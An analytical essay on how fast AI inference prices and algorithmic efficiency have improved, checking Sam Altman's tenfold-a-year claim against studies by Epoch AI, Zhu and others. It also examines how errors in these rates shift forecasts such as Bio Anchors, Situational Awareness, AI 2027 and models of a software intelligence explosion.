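People who use AI mostly notice algorithmic progress as lower prices. The best-known claim about these prices comes from *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months". As evidence, he said that the price per token fell "about 150x" from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. He contrasted this with Moore's law, which "changed the world at 2x every 18 months".

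The tenfold rate is about right for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard. The 150-fold example almost certainly uses the price of a model other than the one Altman named.

### Checking the 150-fold example

OpenAI charges separately for input tokens, the text a user sends, and output tokens, the text the model writes. DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* gives GPT-4's price as $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 at $5 and $15, then released a version in August at $2.50 and $10. In July it launched a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, at $0.15 and $0.60. The last column of the table uses a ratio of three input tokens to one output token, which reproduces the combined prices Epoch AI lists for all four.

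| Model compared with GPT-4 | Fall in input price | Fall in output price | Fall in combined price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6-fold | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12-fold | 6-fold | 8.6-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 200-fold | 100-fold | 143-fold |

Only the price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini comes close to Altman's figure. With four input tokens for every output token, GPT-4o mini is exactly 150 times cheaper.

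The mix-up matters more because GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4 on some tests but not on others. In Epoch AI's data, mini had a higher rating than the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and it solved 48% of a set of hard math problems, while GPT-4's June 2023 version solved 23%. But it didn't match GPT-4's score of 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By mid-2024 the cheapest model that matched that score was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at one-seventeenth of GPT-4's price. The price of GPT-4-level performance had therefore fallen 17-fold or at least 143-fold, depending on the test.

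Altman's example doesn't match his yearly rate either. At a tenfold fall each year, the price would have fallen 22-fold over the 16 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. It actually fell 143-fold, or about 40-fold a year. The 5-fold fall from GPT-4's price to GPT-4o's launch price works out to 4-fold a year.

His comparison with Moore's law sets the price of a finished service against a doubling every 18 months, a rate that people wrongly attribute to Moore. The misquotation weakened his case, because on a logarithmic scale a tenfold yearly fall is 5 times as fast as a doubling every 18 months but 6.6 times as fast as Moore's doubling every two years.

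Fortune (2025) reported in July that Altman said OpenAI seemed "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" because it had driven down the cost of each "unit of intelligence". This claim is harder to check than one about the price per token because there is no standard unit of intelligence.

### What a lower price combines

The price of a token depends on how much calculation it takes, what the calculation costs and how much the seller adds:

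price per token = (operations per token / operations per dollar) / (1 − margin).

The margin is the share of the price left after paying for the computation. Operations per dollar rise when chips get cheaper or when a seller keeps them busier. Operations per token fall when a developer gets the same quality from a smaller model. If competition forces a seller to cut its margin from 75% to 50%, the price halves without any technical progress. Cutting the margin to zero would halve the price again, and any lower price would be subsidized.

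Hardware explains only a small part of a tenfold yearly fall in price. If operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, the growth rate of AI chips' performance per dollar, other causes must account for the remaining factor of 6.7. In a 2024 post on falling prices, the venture capital firm a16z listed several, including training small models on far more text, better instruction tuning, and competition between companies hosting open models, which reduced profit margins.

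*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so competition should keep hosts' profit margins thin. Gundlach's team therefore divided the fall in open-weight models' prices by the improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year. They attributed the faster fall for closed models to competition. That explanation fits the price changes among models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, where closed models suddenly became much cheaper and open ones did not.

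The paper attributes the remaining factor of 3 to algorithmic progress, but that factor would also include any price drop from hosts keeping their chips busier or accepting lower profit margins. A price series can't measure hardware or software progress without assumptions about what else affects prices.

### The price of reaching an old score

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) is the source of the fastest rates of decline. For six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that matched an older model's score. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold, or 200-fold using only data since January 2024.

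The 900-fold annual rate is extrapolated from the prices of four models released within seven months. In May 2024 the cheapest model with GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond was GPT-4o itself, at $7.50 per million tokens. In December Microsoft's small model Phi 4 matched that score for $0.12, so the observed fall was about 62-fold. Fitting a line to the four prices and extending it to a full year gives the 900-fold rate.

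Epoch AI's table contains 21 price trends. Their rates, recalculated from the fitted prices, vary greatly with the length of the record. The nine trends that cover at least 18 months show prices falling about 9-fold to 80-fold a year, while the three that exceed 600-fold a year each cover only seven months. Phi 4, a cheap model, is the last point in nine of the 21 trends, so its price affects all nine of those rates. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue.

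The choice of start date can have a similar effect. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* (2026), the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell over 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, equivalent to 22-fold a year. But Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI had already cut the price to $2 by March 2023, when it released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Starting from that model gives a 29-fold fall over 19 months, or about 8-fold a year.

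### When cheaper tokens make tasks more expensive

A buyer who wants a problem solved pays for all the tokens the model uses:

cost per attempt = price per token × tokens per attempt.

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and sellers charge for the tokens in those steps too. The table compares an older model with a hypothetical reasoning model and ignores the cost of input tokens.

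| | Older model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | 80% |
| Average cost per success | $0.10 | $0.05 |

Tokens cost a fifth as much, each attempt costs four times as much, and each success costs half as much. The last row applies to a buyer who can recognize a failure and try again, with the same chance of success each time. A buyer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may care more about the cost of each attempt and the chance that it succeeds.

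The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of Epoch AI's results, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% on a set of university-level math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million. At a constant price per token, the cost of the output would have fallen 8.6-fold, a drop that doesn't appear in token prices.

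*The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by multiplying token counts by token prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and fits the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date,

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ is the trend in cost at a fixed score. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach's team thought their rate was lower than Epoch AI's because they counted the tokens used, left out the market's first years and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

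Rates of decline vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of achieving the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. The evidence for programming consists of only 21 prices from 19 models.

During the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes both trends. Reasoning models perform better when a user spends more on running them, and each level of performance then quickly gets cheaper. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending. Altman's essay is also consistent with rising costs. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would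 mean that each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost.

Critics of the industry tend to focus on rising bills. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR, 2025) cites Ethan Ding's essay "tokens are getting more expensive" as evidence that AI prices are going up. Ding considers a company whose customers won't pay more than $20 a month. It can lose money even as tokens get cheaper, if its customers insist on the newest model and that model uses many more tokens. Ding's title is misleading about token prices at a fixed quality, but the company's problem is real.

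### A 13-fold yearly fall

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They calculated the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games, including the number of tokens used. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026) reports, the cost had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. Over four quarters, that is

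1 / (1 − 0.47)^4 = 12.7,

or roughly 13-fold a year.

The price fell much faster in the report's example than it did on average. OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 each. Emberson and Roodman give the fall as 725-fold, which is at least 80-fold a year. Costs fell 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model had just reached a new level of capability, but only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long ago a model first reached that level before choosing a rate.

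Emberson and Roodman suggest that sellers can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, but didn't test this. If they are right, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (2026) makes the related point that the cost of producing AI need not fall as fast as its price. Tuning models for the benchmarks would also make a given score cheaper without making useful work equally cheaper.

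Some press coverage claimed more than the data support. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* (2026) describes a fall of hundreds of thousands of times within five years. A 13-fold yearly fall compounds to 370,000-fold over five years, but the benchmark costs start in 2023, and three years at that rate give only 2,200-fold. The article also calls the fall "accelerating" because it is four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing, but a comparison between two rates doesn't show that either is speeding up. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* (2026) says that a task now costs 13 times less than it did with a model from a year ago, which is true on average only for users who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model.

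### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a price index for all the models on sale, including those that were never the cheapest at their level. The index comes from the regression

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ,

where δ takes a different value each month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability, so a better model launched at an old model's price counts as a price fall. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or 40%. The usual method for official software statistics follows the price of each existing product, and it shows a fall of only 7% a year.

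The average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year. The measured fall in price came entirely from the models' greater capability, so it is sensitive to the capability scale. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale because models may have seen their questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but reduced the yearly fall from 40% to 29%. The index depends on the distances between models on the scale, which can be wrong even when the ranking is nearly unchanged. Treating measurement error differently also reduced the fall, from 59% to 32%.

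The estimate also depends on the start and end dates. All of the fall came in 2025, half of it in February and September, when cheap new models entered the data. Starting a month later reduces the yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Ending a month later raises it to 52%, but Zhu found that this increase was an artifact. He had taken earlier prices from archived pages and the August 2026 prices from live ones, so almost every listing seemed to be replaced by a new one. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

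The first version of Zhu's paper included August and reported the 52% fall. It also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, but the revision withdraws that claim. Zhu had re-estimated the regression over a moving window of months. With a seven-month window, the task price fell more slowly than the token price, but with a 13-month window it fell faster. He also had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, so he couldn't observe changes over a model's life. It is still unclear from his data whether the average price of a completed task fell.

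Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The mid-tier rate is faster than a two-year version of Moore's law but slightly slower than the 18-month version Altman used. Du also reports that prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026. That would be a halving about every eight months, faster than either tier, so the 600-fold figure shouldn't be used to derive a rate for either.

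The table shows how much the design of each study affects its result.

| Study | Price measured | Models counted | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Per token, at a fixed score | Cheapest at that score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Per benchmark run, at a fixed score | Best combinations of score and cost | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Per benchmark question, at a fixed score | Cheapest at that score | 13-fold |
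| Du | Per token, by market tier | Economy and mid-tier | 1.9- and 1.6-fold |
| Zhu | Per token, at constant capability | All on sale, equally weighted | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu, existing models | Per token | Each model followed over time | 1.07-fold |

The gap between 13-fold and 1.7-fold is too large to be chance. Part of it may come from giving rarely used models as much weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of Zhu's index fell 7-fold with equal weights and 22-fold when weighted by tokens used. But Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels, and these prices fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Falling token use could explain some of the remaining difference, since Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes it and Zhu's index doesn't. The different periods and capability scales probably matter too.

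Altman's tenfold rate is therefore well supported for buyers who keep the same standard of performance and can change models freely. A company that stays with one model can expect its token price to fall by a few percent a year, and one that always uses the best available model may pay more each year.

List prices in late 2026 fit this pattern. In August, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. In September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $8 per million tokens. That is slightly more than the $7.50 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, a far less capable model, at its launch in May 2024.

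## How errors in past trends change forecasts

A forecast that extrapolates a growth rate turns an error in the rate into an error in the date. If some kind of AI needs G orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have now, and effective compute grows by v orders of magnitude a year, then it arrives in

G / v years.

When G is large, a modest error in the rate v shifts the forecast date by decades. The best-documented example is a forecast that used too slow a rate.

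### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra first used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. The calculations a brain does between birth and age 32 suggested about 10^28 FLOP, and those of all nervous systems over evolution suggested 10^41. She gave most weight to three estimates in between, for a neural network that does as much calculation per second as a brain. Their central values ran from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, depending on how much of the model's activity a developer must observe to tell whether a change improved it.

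She then projected three trends. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years and that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. With a doubling time of 2.5 years for algorithms, effective compute grows by

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 = 2.5 times a year.

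The model's median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, which they can't do for a transformative model that nobody has trained, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that the estimate was weak, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

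*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the forecast's error to this estimate. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a factor of 3. The retrospective's explanation for the gap is that AlexNet was an easy target. That accounts for the part of the shortfall that came from the 16-month figure, about 70% on a logarithmic scale. The other 30% came from Cotra's decision to lengthen that figure.

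The retrospective also states that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. The 3.6 doesn't match the 2.5 above. It may reflect the faster growth in spending that she expected before 2025, or it may be a mistake, since the retrospective also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone.

The table uses a simplified version of the model to show how much each rate matters. It starts from Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars in mid-2025, and counts algorithmic gains from mid-2020. It lists the year effective compute reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the middle of Cotra's three neural-network estimates. Computing prices halve every 2.5 years throughout, and spending stops growing at 300 billion dollars, roughly 1% of United States GDP.

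| Yearly algorithmic gain | Spending doubles every two years | Spending grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 2043 | 2043 |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 2038 | 2036 |
| 2.7 times (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2033 | 2030 |
| 10 times (Ho's judgment) | 2027 | 2027 |

Correcting only the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 2.7 brings the date forward by ten years. Correcting only the growth in spending makes no difference, because at Cotra's algorithmic rate both paths reach the spending ceiling before or around the time they reach the target. This supports the retrospective's verdict, but the table leaves out Cotra's limits on the total algorithmic gain for each biological comparison. Raising the rate in her model without raising those limits would produce a smaller shift.

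The table also helps explain why criticism of the biological comparisons mattered less than it seemed to at the time. An error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement shifts the date by 2.6 years at Cotra's rates, and by only 1.4 years with an algorithmic gain of 2.7 times a year.

A later model by Tom Davidson, published in 2023, added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and had a median of 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that model in 2025, it gave 2030. In the version Crox updated, the better trend data alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift depended on his judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

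Other forecasters were no better than Cotra at predicting the inputs to her model. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute took forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 80 "superforecasters" (people with strong prediction records) and 89 experts. With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100, while her own figures gave about 46% by 2050. Some of the tournament forecasts already looked wrong by 2023, even though participants made them two years after Cotra made hers.

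Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. Her model had made early dates look less likely than they should have because, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number rather than a range. A range of 1.3 to 3 times a year would have given much more weight to the 2030s. Underestimates continued after the figures improved. A post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), acknowledged that forecasts of AI's software engineering ability made on January 14, 2026, seemed much too conservative a month later.

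### Situational Awareness

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. Together they make effective compute grow about tenfold a year. He took his compute figures from Epoch AI's estimates for individual models and his algorithmic rate from its studies of image recognition and language models.

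For the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027, he projected a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in physical compute and a 10- to 1,000-fold algorithmic gain, with a best guess of 100-fold for algorithms. The language-model study's 95% interval of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year compounds to between 10- and 1,600-fold over four years, so his range for algorithms fairly reflected his source. His compute projection has also held up reasonably well. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used 25 times as much compute, compared with the 15 times that his rate implies.

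Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning techniques that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Examples include training on human feedback, working through a problem in steps, and access to tools. He did not give a total for unhobbling in orders of magnitude. His categories overlap little as he used them, because the language-model study measured only pre-training.

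Updating Aschenbrenner's essay with a newer estimate risks double counting. Ho's estimate of 10 times a year covers all of training, including the reasoning methods that Aschenbrenner would have called unhobbling. Over four years it compounds to a factor of 10,000, where Aschenbrenner had 100. Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models on some benchmarks. Multiplying the 10,000 by that gain would count it twice. At the original pace of one order of magnitude a year in Aschenbrenner's essay, this would bring a forecast forward by a year.

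### When AI speeds up the research

Aschenbrenner's most dramatic claim was that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade is worth a factor of 100,000. If g is the normal yearly gain and research runs m times as fast, then the gain in a year is

g^m.

The historical rate is now the base of a power, so a small error in it grows quickly.

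| Normal yearly gain | Gain in a year at 3 times the speed | Gain in a year at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4 times | 110 times |
| 2.7 times | 20 times | 21,000 times |
| 3.2 times (Aschenbrenner) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

The row for 1.6 times uses Gundlach's estimate of progress with model size and training data held fixed. This estimate is probably the most relevant for a year in which research speeds up but compute doesn't, since it leaves out gains from larger training runs. If the estimate is right, a decade of research in one year would be worth two orders of magnitude rather than five. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%.

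*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies on the same kind of multiplier. It assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year through 2027, because chips get 1.35 times better and production grows 1.65-fold each year. It also assumes that the leading company's share of that stock rises, so the company's own computing power grows 3.4-fold a year.

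The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and has AI assistance speed up that half. Algorithmic progress is 50% faster in early 2026 and 50 times as fast by late 2027. Forecasts that far from the historical record depend much more on the assumed speedup than on the compute trend. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, its dates for the full automation of coding were roughly three years later than before. The dates moved mainly because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. It had not found an error in its estimates of past hardware trends.

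### The returns parameter

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress without any growth in computing hardware. AI systems improve the software they run on, which makes them more numerous or better at research, and they then improve the software again. But good ideas also become harder to find, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

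The usual model summarizes this contest in one number, r, the returns to research. If cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Let C be cumulative research and S software efficiency, so that S is proportional to C^r. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research done per year is proportional to S. This gives

dC/dt = k × C^r,

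where k is a constant. The time needed to double C is then proportional to C^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Above r = 1 the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, and below it they get longer.

| Returns, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
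| 1.07 | 0.95 | 8.1 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 years |

Mathematically, growth eventually becomes infinite only if r is above 1. But the time needed for ten doublings differs by only two years between r = 1 and r = 1.07. A forecaster who cares about the next decade therefore needs to know how far r is from 1, as well as which side it is on.

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both in natural logarithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used doubling times from several areas of software and got a range of about 1 to 4. Tadepalli (2026) collected other estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for computer vision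 and chess include 1, while the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, just excludes it.

### Moving the result across the threshold

Tadepalli estimates, from the number of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, that research effort grew by 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.4-fold a year. Software efficiency must have grown faster than that for r to exceed 1. The table keeps his figure for research effort and changes only the historical rate of efficiency gains.

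| Source of the rate | Yearly efficiency gain | Returns, r |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 0.3 |
| Gundlach, fixed model size and data | 1.6 times | 0.5 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 0.6 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| *The Price of Progress*, open-weight models | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Ho's judgment | 10 times | 2.7 |

Published rates for algorithmic progress therefore give anything from a rapid fizzle to a strong explosion, without any change to the theory. Ho makes a related point in his Epoch AI essay. Earlier estimates of r used an efficiency gain of 3 times a year, and he now thinks 10 is closer, which he expects to raise r "several-fold". The formula gives a smaller increase. Because r uses logarithms, replacing 3 with 10 multiplies it by

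ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1.

That is still enough to raise an estimate from 0.6 to 1.3, though Ho adds that progress may have been slower before the recent growth in post-training.

Ho also gives a reason why all these estimates may be too high. If scaling up compute produced much of the measured efficiency gain, then dividing the whole gain by research effort credits researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Given Tadepalli's figure for research growth, r is 1.4 using Forethought's seven-month doubling time for efficiency while compute grew, and 0.7 using its 13-month doubling time at fixed compute. The fixed-compute rate is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, so this correction alone reverses the result by moving r from above 1 to below 1.

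The correction is not conclusive, since the fixed-compute rate mostly reflects the arrival of the Transformer. Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If larger computers allow new kinds of algorithms, research during an explosion that begins when developers can train at 10^32 FLOP may find improvements that past research could not have. That is possible, but the historical record would then be no guide to the explosion. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, though he doesn't rule it out.

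### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, objects to combining all software progress into one number. The standard model implies that enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. He instead divides AI research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform at all.

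In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of automated research barely grows. Each kind of progress has its own returns parameter, and the lower of the two determines the outcome.

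For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in open-weight model prices, after removing hardware gains. The other half is divided equally among the language-model study, the computer vision study, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale. In natural logarithms the average is

1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92,

and the returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The result depends heavily on the weights. Giving all four estimates equal weight lowers the average to 0.79 and the returns to 0.92. Leaving out the last estimate and keeping the others in proportion raises the returns to 1.26. There are reasonable arguments for all three choices. The price estimate is the only one that measures the cost of running a model, which is what determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support, but it comes from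 a few models over 19 months.

The estimate of research effort is just as debatable. Counting the compute used for experiments as an input, along with staff, raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80. The estimate of staff growth also covers the hiring boom after ChatGPT, while three of the four efficiency estimates start in 2012. This mismatch would make the returns look too low if recent efficiency gains were faster than older ones, but the low figure would be right if they were no faster despite the hiring.

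Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. He combines the growth in time horizon with the distribution of task lengths, counts only the 46% of the growth that he attributes to software, and gets capability returns of 3.45. The choice of period matters less here. He uses the doubling time of 131 days since 2023, but the 196-day doubling time for 2019 to 2025 still gives about 2.3. The result is more sensitive to assumptions about task lengths and about how far AI work can make up for scarce human work. With the least favorable values for both, capability returns fall to about 0.5.

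When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

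These figures apply only to the research labor that AI supplies. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the main bottleneck. It also never reaches full automation and gives no special role to AI with better research judgment than any human, so it may omit both obstacles to an explosion and causes of one.

### Thorstad's objection and the researchers behind Moore's law

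The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more basic objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion have given too little evidence for their assumption that self-improving systems can keep growing rapidly for a long time. Most processes that grow quickly slow down as good ideas run out or an essential input becomes scarce. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance. For example, chess programs' ratings rose by roughly the same number of points each year while hardware improved exponentially.

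His evidence on ideas comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* examines how much research it takes to keep various trends going. For Moore's law, they found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a sharp fall in output per researcher that the steady trend had hidden.

That finding refutes anyone who treats Moore's law as progress that continues by itself. It doesn't show that returns to research are below 1. Chip density grew by about 0.35 a year in natural logarithms, and an 18-fold increase in research over 43 years is growth of 0.067 a year. By the same method that researchers use for software, the returns were

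0.35 / 0.067 = 5.2.

Each doubling of effort was therefore accompanied by about five doublings of density. Ideas became harder to find, but each improvement was so large that a feedback loop with these returns would still have accelerated. Defenders of the explosion argument can fairly reply that r already includes diminishing returns.

Thorstad's objection still applies to the assumption that r stays constant. Every estimate above is an average over past years, and some of the easiest gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. If r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.05 with each doubling of cumulative research, it reaches 1 after ten doublings, by which time efficiency has improved about 7,000-fold. If r starts at 1.07 and falls at the same rate, it drops below 1 after two doublings, and efficiency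 improves only about fourfold.

So the objection is strong if returns are near Tadepalli's central estimate and much weaker if they are near Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models. High initial returns could allow an enormous burst of progress even if growth eventually stopped. The point about chess ratings is separate, because r measures efficiency, and a 7,000-fold gain in efficiency need not make a system 7,000 times as capable in any other sense.

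### Conclusions that don't need an exact rate

Two conclusions hold at every rate in dispute, though neither implies a date for transformative AI. Training a model to a fixed standard has become cheaper each year. Even if algorithms improved by only 12% a year, the most pessimistic figure from Whitfill's argument, effective compute per dollar would still grow 1.7 times a year, because chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year. Effective compute in the largest training runs also grew much faster than Moore's law from 2018 to 2024, since physical compute alone grew about fourfold a year.

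Policy proposals often combine a conclusion that holds at any positive rate of progress with one that depends on the exact rate. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they use this to justify restrictions on algorithmic research. A fixed limit would weaken over time at any positive rate, but how soon is much less certain. The table shows when a run at the limit would match the capability that 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute used for GPT-4, could achieve with the methods available when the limit began.

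| Yearly algorithmic gain under the limit | Time to a 20-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 1.3 years |

Forethought argues that if past gains depended mostly on scale, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and banning research would be less necessary. The slowest rate in the table would then be the best guide. Even so, a government that planned for a rate of 1.6 and got 10 would have about five years less than it expected.

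Scale dependence has the opposite effect on plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithms. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. If an existing method's advantage grows as the cube root of compute, that millionfold increase would multiply the advantage by 100 without any new discovery. Larger runs would also make new scale-dependent methods easier to notice, because even a poorly implemented version would clearly beat the older design.
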